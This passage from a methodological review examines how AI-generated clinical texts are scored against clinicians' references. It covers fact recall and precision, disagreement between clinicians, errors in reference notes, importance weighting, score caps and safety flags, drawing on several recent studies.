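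The averages should come with a measure of spread. Llama's edits lost 191 of the physicians' 934 facts before correction for wrong flags. This could mean that every reply lost about a fifth of its facts, or that 33 replies of average length lost everything and the other 130 lost nothing. Micro and macro recall would be close to 0.80 for both patterns, but a system with the second pattern would be far more dangerous to use without review. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* gives medians and quartiles alongside its means, which would help to distinguish such systems. For short replies, the share that lost at least one fact and the share that lost half or more would be easier to interpret, because a reply with two facts can only score 0, 0.5 or 1.

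An average over mostly easy questions can make a weak system look nearly as good as a strong one, so hard questions are worth examining separately. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), Soni and Demner-Fushman had medical students rate 28 AI systems' answers to 100 patients' questions. The systems' ratings were close together on easy questions and further apart on hard ones.

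The same study found that automatic scores agreed with human judgment better when they ranked whole systems than when they rated single answers. Those scores measured text similarity and citations, but the judge-model errors described earlier suggest similar caution about fact recall on single replies. A recall of 0 on one reply may reflect a lost instruction, an overly strict judge or an empty list of facts. An evaluator should therefore have a clinician read the lowest-scoring replies next to the originals, and publish the clinician's findings with the averages.

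## When the clinician's response is the yardstick

Fact recall and fact precision treat the reference response as complete and correct. If a generated response includes something the clinician left out, its precision falls. If the clinician made a mistake, the generated response has to repeat it to get full recall. References have gaps and errors, so a low score can be due to the reference as well as the model.

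### How much two clinicians' replies overlap

Scoring one clinician's reply against another's shows how much depends on who wrote the reference. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) had a primary care physician and two primary care nurses answer the same 40 patient messages. A model wrote the messages to imitate real ones, and each came with a summary of a real patient's chart. The clinicians were asked what they would include if they had unlimited time, and they answered on a form with a separate box for each kind of content, such as questions about symptoms, treatment plans and what to do if things get worse. Each reply served as the reference for scoring the other two as drafts, which gives six comparisons per message and 240 in total.

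Their scoring method, EditJudge, uses sentences instead of atomic facts:

1. Split the reference reply into sentences.
2. For each sentence, have a judge model copy out the matching content from the draft, or return "NO MATCH".
3. Delete all the matched content from the draft and count the sentences left over.

Let M be the number of reference sentences with a match, W the number without one (which the clinician would have to write), and D the number of leftover draft sentences (which the clinician would have to delete). Then

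Recall = M / (M + W)

Precision = M / (M + D)

Two passages match if the clinician wouldn't need to rewrite the draft's version to get the same meaning. Expressions of sympathy count too, so "I'm sorry you've been feeling nauseous" matches "I'm sorry to hear about your new symptoms". On 50 test cases, the judge model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time on whether there was a match. All the drafts in that test came from one small model, so the judge may be less accurate on replies by clinicians.

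| Draft | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another clinician's reply | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

The clinicians' precision and recall are nearly equal because each reply in a pair serves once as the draft and once as the reference. Gemini covered more of the reference than a colleague did, but it also wrote more. Recall divided by precision is (M + D) / (M + W), which is roughly the length of the draft relative to the reference. By this ratio, Gemini's drafts had about twice as many sentences as the references.

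In one message, a patient with seasonal allergies asked for something stronger or an appointment. One clinician expressed sympathy and asked which medications the patient had tried and what had helped. Another asked six questions, including ones about fevers and shortness of breath, then told the patient to call for an appointment and to call the triage nurses if the symptoms got worse. The replies overlap only in the question about medications that had helped. If the shorter reply is the reference, the longer one has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1/8, although neither reply is wrong. Scoring by atomic facts would probably work even worse for this pair, because a question contains no claim that the other text could entail.

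The clinicians' F1 of 0.24 is what a competent colleague scores, and a model that knows nothing about the individual clinician's habits can't be expected to do much better. It isn't a strict ceiling, since Gemini scored 0.26. Gemini's score therefore doesn't show that its drafts are poor, or that they are as good as a colleague's. F1 ignores what the unmatched sentences contain, and a model's might include dangerous advice where a colleague's would probably be reasonable. The baseline is also rough, with only three clinicians and 40 messages, and Gemini's score comes from the full set of 100.

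Some of the differences between the clinicians concern safety. For about half of the messages, at least one clinician explained what to do if the symptoms got worse and at least one did not. For the rest, none did. Some clinicians told the researchers that such instructions burden patients more than they help. A generated reply that leaves out "go to the emergency department if you get chest pain" therefore loses recall only if the clinician who wrote the reference included that instruction.

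Physicians seem to agree much more about what is true than about what belongs in an answer. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated answers to 100 patient questions. Each question had one answer by a physician and two by models, and three physicians rated each answer. When they rated single sentences, their agreement (a version of kappa) was 0.90 on correctness but only 0.32 on relevance. This version of kappa can be high simply because nearly every sentence is correct, so 0.90 may overstate their agreement. When they rated whole answers, agreement on relevance was 0.71, so they could mostly agree on whether an answer addressed the question but not on which sentences it needed.

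The style of the reference reports can change which model ranks first. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, had a model rewrite radiologists' chest X-ray reports in other common reporting styles. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewritten reports and judged that 98.8% preserved the clinical meaning. The researchers then scored the same reports from nine models against the original and rewritten references. On one established score, condensing the normal findings in the references moved one model from third place to first and the previous leader to second.

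None of the scores tested is exactly fact recall or fact precision, but these would probably shift too. Suppose a generated report lists three findings: clear lungs, no fluid around them and no collapse of either lung. Precision is 1.0 if the reference lists the same three, but a strict judge may reject them all if the reference contains only "No acute abnormality".

Jeong and colleagues advise choosing references that follow the reporting style the users want, so a hospital that wants short reports should use short references. For patient messages, the evaluator can have a second clinician answer a sample of the questions and publish that clinician's score next to the model's. Comparing only the kinds of content in each reply, such as symptom questions or treatment plans, also reduces the effect of personal style. When Seegmiller and colleagues did this, the clinicians' F1 against each other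 rose to 0.62. But this method misses differences in detail, such as whether a reply recommends 400 mg or 800 mg of ibuprofen.

### Questions with more than one right answer

A clear question about a patient's chart can still have several correct answers. The answer to "How is her kidney function?" could be the latest blood test, the trend over five years or the effect of a new drug. Cahoon and colleagues measured how much this matters in BRIE, their benchmark of questions about hospital charts.

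Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote BRIE's questions and reference answers from facts in each patient's earlier notes, and two physicians reviewed each pair. The researchers kept 508 questions for which at least one reviewer found nothing missing, irrelevant or invented in the answer. Both reviewers accepted the answer to only 308 of them. Most of the 50 disagreements the researchers examined were about how much detail to include and were unlikely to affect treatment.

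Across the nine models, each with up to five ways of receiving the patient's notes, average recall ranged from 0.28 to 0.78 and average precision from 0.17 to 0.63. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall, 0.78, when it received the most recent notes, with a precision of 0.43. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, had also written the references, which may be part of the reason its answers matched them.

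To see how much a single reference answer lowers the scores, the researchers took 100 questions and had a model propose other ways to read each one, with a different time frame, topic or level of detail. The model then wrote an answer for each reading, using only facts from the chart. Four physicians checked whether each new answer also correctly answered the original question. At least one new answer did so for 87 of the questions, and those 87 had about three valid alternatives each.

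The researchers then scored each response against all the valid answers and took the best result. Recall rose by 0.12 on average and precision by 0.14. The best and worst systems kept their ranks, but one set-up of the model Kimi K2.6 moved from tenth to fourth in recall.

Cahoon and colleagues call this the most optimistic scenario, and some of the gain is probably luck. The best of several scores tends to be higher than one chosen in advance, even if the model's response doesn't reflect a particular reading. If recall varied at random between reference answers with a standard deviation of 0.12, the best of four would beat the original by about 0.12 on average. That much variation is plausible because BRIE's answers have a median of five facts, so a single fact can change recall by 0.20.

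Taking the best recall and the best precision separately can inflate the scores further. The description of the method seems to allow this. Suppose a response contains four facts, A to D:

| Reference answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A to H | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Best of each score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The response gets a perfect score although it matches neither answer well. To prevent this, the evaluator can pick the reference answer with the highest F1 and take both precision and recall from it. Every question should also have the same number of reference answers, since more answers mean more chances of a lucky match. It is worth reporting the average score over all valid answers alongside the best score.

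Scoring a generated reply against whichever clinician's response it matches best can hide unsafe omissions. If two clinicians tell a patient to go to the emergency department for chest pain and a third doesn't mention it, a generated reply can omit the warning and still get full recall against the third.

### True statements that the reference leaves out

Cahoon and colleagues found support in the charts for 99.2% of the facts they sampled, so most of the statements that lowered precision on BRIE were true. Claude Opus 4.7's precision was 0.43, which means 57 of every 100 facts in its responses were missing from the reference answer. If its responses were as faithful as the sample, fewer than one of those 57 would lack support in the notes.

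The check required only one supporting passage anywhere in the chart. The patients had a median of 400 notes each, and these can contradict one another. A response that lists a drug the patient stopped taking two years ago would pass if an old note mentions it. The 99.2% therefore shows that the models rarely invented details, but some of the details may have been out of date.

When Gemini answered general medical questions without seeing the physician's reply, its precision was only 0.40, which Luo and colleagues describe as a catastrophic failure of factual grounding. They also acknowledge that such answers "may be medically sound but factually divergent" from what the physician would say. Their scores can't distinguish a medically sound answer from a dangerous one, because nobody checked the other 60% of the facts against the medical literature. Such a check would have been possible, since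 the questions were all general.

A second physician couldn't have known what the first would choose to write either, and might also have scored low. The researchers could have tested this with 14 more replies.

*HealMed* (2026), a test of medical answers in several languages, handles extra content differently. Its scoring rules use the reference as the main guide to what an answer should contain, but do not penalise correct and relevant information just because the reference lacks it. Omissions count mainly when the missing information matters for correctness, safety or clinical interpretation. These rules are fairer to good answers, but they require the grader to know whether an extra statement is correct, whereas a judge of entailment only has to compare two texts.

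Extra material can do harm even when it's true. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited model-written answers to patients described them as generally accurate and complete. But they complained that the answers spread one or two sentences' worth of information over several paragraphs, which might confuse patients.

The kind of extra material matters as well as the amount. Seegmiller and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the content of clinicians' replies and of drafts by three small open models. With a minimal prompt, 82% of the drafts included a treatment plan or similar medical instruction, compared with 19% of the clinicians' replies. Questions about symptoms appeared in 2% of the drafts and 36% of the clinicians' replies. A draft that recommends treatment before anyone has asked about the symptoms can be bad medicine even if every statement in it is true. Low precision would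 flag such a draft, but a check against medical literature might miss it.

### What the clinician knew and the model didn't

A physician who writes a discharge summary has usually spoken to the patient and decided what should happen next. A model that drafts the summary from earlier notes doesn't have this information. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* measures how much of the physician's summary the notes support, using 200 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records. The physicians' summaries contained 33,522 facts, but the notes the models received supported only 6,301 of them, or 18.8%. A summary that included every supported fact and nothing else would have a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.19.

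The researchers' method, FairSumEval, checks every fact in both summaries twice, once against the notes and once against the other summary. These are the totals for Llama-3.3-70B:

| | Physicians' facts that Llama included | Physicians' facts that Llama omitted | Llama's facts that the physicians included | Llama's facts that the physicians didn't include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes support the fact | 2,091 | 4,210 | 3,240 | 3,574 |
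| Notes don't support it | 516 | 26,705 | 946 | 2,657 |

Ordinary fact recall combines both rows and gives (2,091 + 516) / 33,522, or 0.08. Counting only the physicians' facts that were in the notes gives 2,091/6,301, or 0.33. Most of the facts Llama appeared to omit weren't in the notes, but it also left out two-thirds of those that were.

The table also separates two kinds of facts that Llama included but the physicians left out of their summaries. The notes supported 3,574 of these facts but not the other 2,657, which made up a quarter of all the facts Llama wrote. A reviewer looking for invented content should start with the unsupported ones.

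FairSumEval combines the counts into an overlap score for each row. Let R be the number of the physician's facts in the row and G the number of generated facts. Because the two directions give different numbers of matches, the method averages them:

Shared = (physician's facts that the generated summary entails + generated facts that the physician's summary entails) / 2

Overlap = shared / (R + G − shared)

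For the top row, the shared count is (2,091 + 3,240) / 2 = 2,665.5. The overlap is 2,665.5 / (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5), or 0.255. For facts without support in the notes, the overlap averaged only 0.030 over the hospital stays. The researchers report the two scores separately because the score for supported facts measures summarising, while the score for unsupported facts mostly measures guessing what the physician knew or decided.

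Like F1, the overlap score can hide which kind of error a model makes. Med42, a model specialised for medicine, had a lower overlap on supported facts than Llama (0.236), but it included 2,700 of the physicians' 6,301 supported facts, a recall of 0.43. It scored lower because it added more facts from the notes that the physicians had left out. A hospital that worries most about omissions might prefer Med42.

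The 18.8% depends on what the researchers counted as evidence. They left out laboratory results and medication orders stored outside the notes, and these could support many more of the physicians' facts. They also cut the latest notes, which are the most likely to mention discharge plans, from 86 of the 200 stays because the models could read only about 5,650 tokens of notes per stay. The share was even lower, 14.3%, for stays where all the notes fit, so these cuts don't explain the low figure.

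Errors by the judge model may matter more. An audit with Claude Opus 4.6 reversed about 10% of the verdicts that the notes supported a fact and 14% of the verdicts that they didn't. If Claude's verdicts were correct, and if these rates hold for the physicians' facts, the notes would support 0.188 × 0.90 + 0.812 × 0.14, or about 28%, of those facts. The limit on recall would still be low, but about 50% higher than the original 18.8% suggests.

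Selecting models by how closely their output resembles the physician's text can reward the wrong ability. Llama's ROUGE-L scores correlated at 0.49 with overlap on unsupported facts, but only at 0.10 with overlap on supported ones. A developer who tried to raise ROUGE-L might get a model that is better at guessing follow-up plans but no better at reading the notes.

Replies to patients have the same problem. Seegmiller and colleagues also compared drafts by small models with 300 replies that clinicians had actually sent. The best method averaged an F1 of 0.15 against these replies, compared with 0.20 on imitation messages with replies written for the study. The researchers suspect that the real replies drew on knowledge scattered through the hospital's records that the models couldn't see. Real replies are also hastier and contain standard blocks of text, so missing knowledge may not be the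 only cause of the lower score.

To measure how well a model uses its information, an evaluator should therefore save the model's exact input and calculate recall only over the facts in the clinician's response that the input supports. The evaluator should still count the unsupported facts, because they show how much a clinician would have to add to the draft.

### Errors in the reference

Clinicians' texts also contain mistakes. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, and the average was 10.7 in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. In PriMock57, they found 1,030 discrepancies of all sizes and graded 345 of them critical. Missing facts made up 56%, followed by outright errors and guesses recorded as certainties.

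Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave out things said in the consultation, so the clinicians probably left out some of the missing facts deliberately. It would be unfair to call those omissions errors, but wrong facts and false certainty are harder to defend.

Each kind of discrepancy penalises an accurate generated note in its own way:

| What the reference note does | Effect on an accurate generated note |
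|---|---|
| Leaves out a fact that the generated note includes | Precision falls |
| States a wrong fact | Recall falls, and the correct fact lowers precision |
| Records a guess as certain | Recall falls |

In one consultation, the clinician told the patient "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise), but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. A generated note that kept the clinician's uncertainty wouldn't entail that diagnosis, so it would lose recall, while a note that repeated the false certainty would incur no penalty.

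An automatic scorer can wrongly reject an answer because the reference answer contains an error. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of questions about hospital records, an emergency physician reviewed 241 records of answers. The physician rated 44% of the reference answers fully correct, 29.5% wrong and 19.5% in need of revision. Errors in the reference answers explained 63% of the scorer's wrongful rejections. One person's judgment is weak evidence for the exact percentages, but it suggests that a reviewer should check the reference as well as the generated answer whenever a fact doesn't match.

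Fox and colleagues therefore corrected the notes before testing any judge models on them. They used a list of each transcript's facts that one model had written and other models had audited. They tested the listing step on consultations whose facts human authors had already written down, and it recovered 646 of 650. Even so, 17 of the 98 repaired notes failed the strictest final check.

Replies to patients usually have no transcript to check against, but a second clinician can use the patient's chart to correct any errors in the reference reply. It is better to do this before reading any generated replies, because the corrections could otherwise favour the model whose reply the clinician had just read.

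### When one clinician's text is the right target

When a model edits a physician's reply, as in Luo and colleagues' study, the original is the right reference. The physician has already decided what to tell this patient, and the model's task is to change the tone. Adding other physicians' replies as references would make the test worse, because the model could replace this physician's advice with a colleague's without losing points. Here an unsupported addition is a fault even if it's true, because it would go out under the physician's name though the physician didn't choose to include it.

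A single reference also makes sense for predicting how much a particular clinician will have to change a draft. Seegmiller and colleagues chose one for this reason. They interpret F1 as the share of editing that a draft saves and estimate that the best models would cut it by about a quarter. In terms of the earlier counts,

F1 = 2M / (2M + W + D)

A clinician editing the draft keeps M sentences, deletes D and writes W new ones. The denominator of F1, (M + W) + (M + D), is the effort of writing the whole reply and deleting the whole draft, one sentence at a time. F1 is the fraction of that effort the draft saves. But a clinician can discard a useless draft in one step.

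If a clinician's reply has ten sentences, a draft with Gemini's average precision of 0.20 and recall of 0.43 provides 4.3 of them. The clinician has to write the other 5.7 and find and delete about 17 unwanted sentences, which could easily take longer than writing all ten from scratch. Recall and precision show this trade-off between writing saved and deleting added, but it can't be seen from the F1 of 0.26 alone.

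The estimate may also be too pessimistic, because the clinicians wrote their replies without seeing a draft. People often accept a sensible sentence that they wouldn't have written themselves. One doctor in *Editing with AI* reported changing only "a few timelines" and added that these "are specific to each doctor".

*Actionable Feedback* (2026) allows for this when it uses a clinician's text to revise a model's draft account of a hospital stay. Its rules replace vague wording with the clinician's specific drug, dose or date, and match the clinician's level of certainty. If the draft says "the patient had sepsis" and the clinician wrote that treatment was for possible sepsis, the revision says the sepsis was possible. The rules allow cutting details found only in the draft if they are repetitive or generic, so a useful detail can stay even if the clinician didn't mention it.

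One reference per question can also be enough for ranking systems. Soni and Demner-Fushman compared their automatic rankings of systems with the medical students' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With one clinician-written answer per question as the reference, tau was 0.56 for BERTScore and 0.44 for ROUGE-1 when the students' rankings were based on whether the answers addressed the patients' questions. When the reference was the patient's question plus the essential sentences from the clinical note, some scores tended to rank the systems in the opposite order to the students, including BLEU, another word-overlap score, which had a tau of −0.39.

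These scores measure similarity of wording or meaning rather than individual facts, but a single reference probably works for both kinds of score for the same reason. If a clinician leaves out an obvious piece of advice, every system that includes it loses precision, and the comparison between those systems hardly changes. The comparison does change when one system shares the clinician's habits and another doesn't, as happened with the chest X-ray reports.

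For drafts already in use, the text the clinician finally sends is an appealing reference because it shows which sentences the clinician kept, but those sentences may include the draft's mistakes. In the earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. Any mistake they missed would become part of the reference, and the draft would score higher for containing it. A clinic can estimate the size of this effect by having some clinicians answer the same messages without a draft, then looking for facts that appear only in the replies based on a draft.

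## Weighting facts by clinical importance

Suppose a physician's reply contains ten facts. One generated reply omits only "call us if you have chest pain", and another omits only the clinic's opening hours. Both have a fact recall of 0.90, although the first omission is far more dangerous.

An evaluator can separate the two replies by giving each reference fact a weight. Let wⱼ be the weight of fact j, and let eⱼ be 1 if the generated response entails the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Then

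Weighted recall = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

With equal weights, the score is ordinary fact recall. If the warning has a weight of 5, the opening hours 1 and the other eight facts 2 each, the total is 22. The reply without the warning scores 17/22, or 0.77, and the reply without the opening hours scores 21/22, or 0.95.

Even with weights, the same omission lowers the score less when the physician's reply is longer. If the physician had written thirty more facts of weight 2, the total weight would be 82, and a generated reply that omitted only the warning would score 77/82, or 0.94.

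A statement still counts more if the splitter cuts it into more facts. The evaluator can prevent this by weighting whole statements and dividing each statement's weight among its facts. The physicians who wrote the criteria for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) similarly merged or separated overlapping criteria so that no medical claim counted twice.

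Many evaluations still use equal weights. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria per case. Its developers acknowledge that this doesn't capture how much errors differ in severity, and leave weights to future work.

### Must-have facts

The simplest scheme uses only the weights 1 and 0. For K-QA, the dataset of questions from an online medical platform, six physicians sorted the 1,589 statements in the reference answers into 892 "must have" statements, which are crucial to tell the patient, and 697 "nice to have" statements, which are useful but not clinically crucial. The sorting took about 20 person-hours. The physicians, who hadn't written the answers, discussed the statements until they agreed, so the labels don't show how often they would have disagreed if they had worked alone.

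Manes and colleagues calculate recall over the must-have statements only. They don't penalize an answer for missing supplementary statements because a physician's choice of these may be somewhat arbitrary. In their tests in early 2024, GPT-4 with three example answers in its prompt did best, covering 67.7% of the must-have statements. Without the examples it covered 57.5%, and MedAlpaca, a small model trained for medicine, covered 31.4%. These models are now long out of date.

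The examples also lengthened GPT-4's answers from 63 to 133 words, which may explain part of the improvement. Weighted recall rewards longer answers, as ordinary recall does, so it must still be used alongside fact precision.

A patient needs all of the must-have statements, but average coverage can be high even when few responses include them all. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) used 100 of the K-QA questions and 100 exam-style questions. They reported both the share of must-have statements that each response covered and a stricter score, which is 1 if the response covers all of them and 0 otherwise. K-QA answers have 4.4 must-have statements on average. A system with a 67.7% chance of covering each statement, independently of the others, would cover all the must-have statements only 21% of the time for an answer with four.

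The stricter score also changed more when Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages retrieved from medical sources. The share of must-have statements covered fell by 0.4 percentage points, while the share of complete responses fell by 2.5 points, a net loss of five responses out of 200.

### Facts that point to a diagnosis

Two weights can't distinguish a vital fact from a merely important one. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, use a finer scale for summaries of what patients tell their doctors. Doctors use these summaries to work out what might be wrong, so the weight of an omitted fact depends on its bearing on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. GPT-4 carries out the steps:

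1. List the facts in the conversation and identify those missing from the summary.
2. Write a differential diagnosis of up to ten conditions.
3. Label each fact "critical", "important" or "other", according to how much the differential diagnosis depends on it. The penalties for omitting it are 1, 0.5 and 0.1.
4. For each condition, group the supporting facts by the bodily process they point to, and do the same for the facts against it. A fact in a group of size |S| also gets a penalty of 1/|S|.
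5. Take the highest penalty for each omitted fact and add these up.

The fourth step keeps clues to unlikely diseases from being underweighted. Omitting "The patient loves iceberg lettuce" would normally carry a penalty of 0.1. But if it is the only fact pointing to *Listeria*, a foodborne infection, it is alone in its group and the penalty is 1. Pain and swelling in the same spot both suggest inflammation, so they share a group. The penalty for omitting either is 0.5, because a doctor who reads about the other can still suspect inflammation.

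In one example, a woman with heart failure complained of fatigue and dizziness, and the summary omitted five facts. Her low haemoglobin had a weight of 1 and her slightly reduced heart function 0.5. A trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers, and the absence of breathlessness or trouble lying flat had a weight of 0.1 each, bringing the total to 1.8. The weight for the absence of breathing problems seems too low, because she also had swollen legs, and doctors ask about breathing to find out whether heart failure is getting worse.

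Adding up penalties can also rank summaries in the wrong order. Schumacher and colleagues compare a summary that omits one critical fact, a patient's swollen ankles, with one that omits five less important facts about another patient. The single omission has a penalty of 1.0, while the five have penalties of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, or 1.7 in total. The summary with the critical omission therefore gets the better score, although Schumacher and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that the weights sort summaries sensibly.

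Weighting omissions by clinical importance did not change the ranking of the eight models. The average number of omissions ranged from 3.7 for GPT-4 to 9.8 for Llama 2, and the average total penalty ranged from 2.4 to 6.5. The penalty per omission was almost identical for every model, between 0.62 and 0.66. In this test, weighting was more useful for finding bad summaries than for choosing a model.

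These weights suit a summary that a doctor will use to make a diagnosis, but they would be much less suitable for a reply to a patient. "Call us if you have chest pain" would probably get the lowest weight because it doesn't help anyone diagnose the patient's present complaint.

### What a visit note needs

Kalavantavanich and colleagues, who evaluate notes of Thai consultations, designed six levels of importance with physicians:

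| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis-impacting | Symptoms, examination findings and test results for the current visit |
| Treatment-impacting | Medications, procedures and follow-up plans |
| Required | Details that every record must have, such as drug allergies and smoking |
| Follow-up-relevant | Advice given to the patient, referrals and treatment goals |
| Future-reference | Background that may matter later, such as unrelated family history |
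| Irrelevant | Repetition, vague complaints and administrative details |

They report recall over all the facts and over only those in the top three levels. On 44 real consultations, GPT-5.4's notes contained 55.7% of all the facts and 64.3% of those in the top three levels. When the prompt told the model to sort the facts by level before writing, these figures rose to 62.6% and 74.6%. Recall over the top three levels is fairer to a concise note, because recall over all the facts also penalises it for leaving out irrelevant ones.

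Advice to the patient is only at the fourth level, so the chest pain warning would probably not count toward the second score. This may be acceptable for a note that another doctor will read, but an evaluator of patient messages would need to move such advice to the top level.

The model Gemini 2.5 Pro assigns the levels. On 571 facts from 23 consultations, it chose the same level as a physician 81.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.743. This is good agreement, but the comparison included only one physician, so it doesn't show how well two physicians would agree.

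The model's mistakes seem larger than Kalavantavanich and colleagues suggest. They report an average error of 0.604 levels and conclude that the model usually confuses neighbouring levels. But if that average includes the 81.1% of facts with no error, the remaining 18.9% must be off by about 3.2 levels on average. One possible cause is the rule that a redundant fact is irrelevant. A symptom could move from the first level to the last depending on whether the model labels it redundant.

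### Learning weights from old summaries

Hospitals already have millions of summaries that show which facts clinicians chose to include. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used summaries of 5,000 hospital stays to train a model of importance. GPT-5-mini first compared 2.9 million sentences from the patients' notes with the summaries and found that the summaries reflected about 36% of them, directly or indirectly. The researchers then trained a smaller model to estimate how likely a clinician would be to include a sentence's content, given the sentence and its context.

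For a new patient, the method selects the 100 sentences with the highest probabilities, and a judge model checks which of them the generated summary omits. The method outputs a list of possible omissions rather than a score, but the probabilities could be used as weights in weighted recall. This resembles the older Pyramid method, in which annotators count how many summaries include a fact, except that here a model predicts how often summaries would include it.

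Two clinicians reviewed each method's ten highest-ranked omissions for each of 25 patients, without knowing which method had found them. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 omissions from the method based on past decisions clinically meaningful, compared with 83 of 250 when GPT-5-mini rated importance directly. However, the clinicians were not shown any deliberately trivial or already covered sentences, so it is unclear how often they would have judged such sentences meaningful.

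The probability that doctors include a fact in a summary reflects their habits, which can differ from the fact's importance. Suppose a chest scan for pneumonia also shows a small lump that needs another scan in six months. If doctors in a hurry have often left such findings out of their summaries, the model will learn to give them a low weight, even though missing the second scan could let a cancer grow. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may not contain everything important. Their data also come from internal medicine at one hospital, and other departments may have different habits.

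### When one omission limits the score

With any of these weights, a response can make up for a dangerous omission by including enough other facts. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore propose a cap on the score of any response that misses a safety-critical item. If c is the cap, one way to write this is

Capped recall = the smaller of weighted recall and c, if the response misses a critical fact

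If the chest pain warning is marked as critical and the cap is 0.50, a reply that omits the warning scores 0.50 whether the physician wrote ten facts or forty. Without the cap, it would score 0.77 with ten facts and 0.94 with forty. A cap could also correct the order of the two summaries in the ankle-swelling example. Jiang and colleagues describe caps as a design proposal that nobody has yet validated.

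In a small study, *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), clinicians wrote five difficult cases with 184 criteria, weighted from 1 for trivial to 5 for critical. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority.

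The evidence for an inversion is weak. Only ten criteria had a weight of 1, and the models did no better on criteria of weight 3 or 4 (24% to 46%) than on the critical ones. The researchers also kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 0.60. The low scores are still worrying, but the models may have struggled with clinical content generally, not especially with the most important content.

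The study also shows that weights make little difference when too many items are critical. Of the 184 criteria, 108 had the top weight. Pooling all the criteria gives unweighted scores of 33% for Gemini, 36% for GPT and 45% for Claude, and weighted scores of 31%, 34% and 43%. A cap would not have separated the models any better. It would have applied to all fifteen responses, because every case had at least two critical criteria that all three models missed.

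Caps also increase the effect of judge errors on scores. In the test described earlier, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 3.9% of the facts that experts considered entailed. If a reference has five critical facts and the errors are independent, GPT-4o would wrongly cap 18% of the responses that contain all five. It also accepted many unsupported facts, so a response that omits a critical warning could often escape the cap. A clinician should check the verdicts on critical facts, which is feasible if there are only a few per response.

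*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends a separate safety flag instead. Before anyone reads the responses, the case writers list the hazards, the unacceptable omissions and the acceptable alternatives. An assessor then flags any response with a listed hazard or omission and records the text responsible. The flag doesn't change the score, so a reader can see both how much the response covered and whether it missed something essential. An unflagged response may still be unsafe, since it may contain an error that nobody listed.

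### Who decides what matters

Flags, caps and weights are only as reliable as the importance labels they use. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the severity of the same clinical details without written rules, the models' kappa was 0.18. With a written rubric that defined the grades, two models reached 0.66.

The rubric probably helped, but the two pairs of models also differed in other ways. The first pair were successive versions from the same family and graded 171 details, while the second pair came from different families and graded 683. One family's grades with the rubric agreed only modestly with its earlier grades (kappa 0.39), and the rubric made the models grade more severely. Written rules can therefore make raters more consistent by shifting all their grades in the same direction, without necessarily making the grades more accurate.

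Two clinicians who used the rubric on separate sets of findings matched its existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. But there are only three grades, so a difference of one grade can separate a critical fact from a supporting one. The clinicians also tended to err in opposite directions.

Physicians disagree about importance in the other studies as well. Schumacher and colleagues report that doctors agreed with 89.3% of GPT-4's importance labels, but the doctors may have been influenced by seeing those labels before giving their own. When three doctors labelled a separate set of 51 facts, kappa between pairs was 0.62 to 0.68. One fact was that a woman with an injured leg avoided stairs. Two doctors considered it critical and the third only important, perhaps because other facts already showed that she had trouble walking. In the review by Lin and colleagues,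 at least one of the two clinicians considered 141 omissions meaningful, but both considered only 71 of them meaningful.

Such disagreements can change a score considerably. If a second physician weighted the chest pain warning 3 and the opening hours 2, the two replies at the start would score 0.86 and 0.90 instead of 0.77 and 0.95. The evaluator can have two clinicians set weights independently, then report the scores under both sets and the unweighted score.

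The right weight for a fact also depends on the patient. Opening hours matter more to someone who has to collect a blood thinner before a long weekend, and "take ibuprofen with food" matters more to a patient who has had a stomach ulcer. Fixed weights for each type of fact ignore these differences. Clinicians should set the weights after reading the patient's question and chart, but before reading any generated replies.

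### Harmful additions

Weights on reference facts don't measure how harmful an addition is. Suppose a physician's response doesn't mention blood thinners, and a generated reply keeps everything in it but adds "you can stop taking your blood thinner". The reply's weighted recall is still 1.0. Fact precision counts the added sentence as one unsupported addition, just as it would count advice about a cushioned bicycle seat. K-QA's count of contradictions would also miss the harm, because nothing in the physician's response contradicts the addition.

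One remedy is to list dangerous statements in advance. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* includes criteria for both expected and prohibited behaviour, with weights that reflect the potential harm of an error. Jiang and colleagues similarly propose sorting items into required, optional and prohibited, with negative weights for unsafe content. But a model may generate dangerous statements that the physicians writing the list did not foresee.

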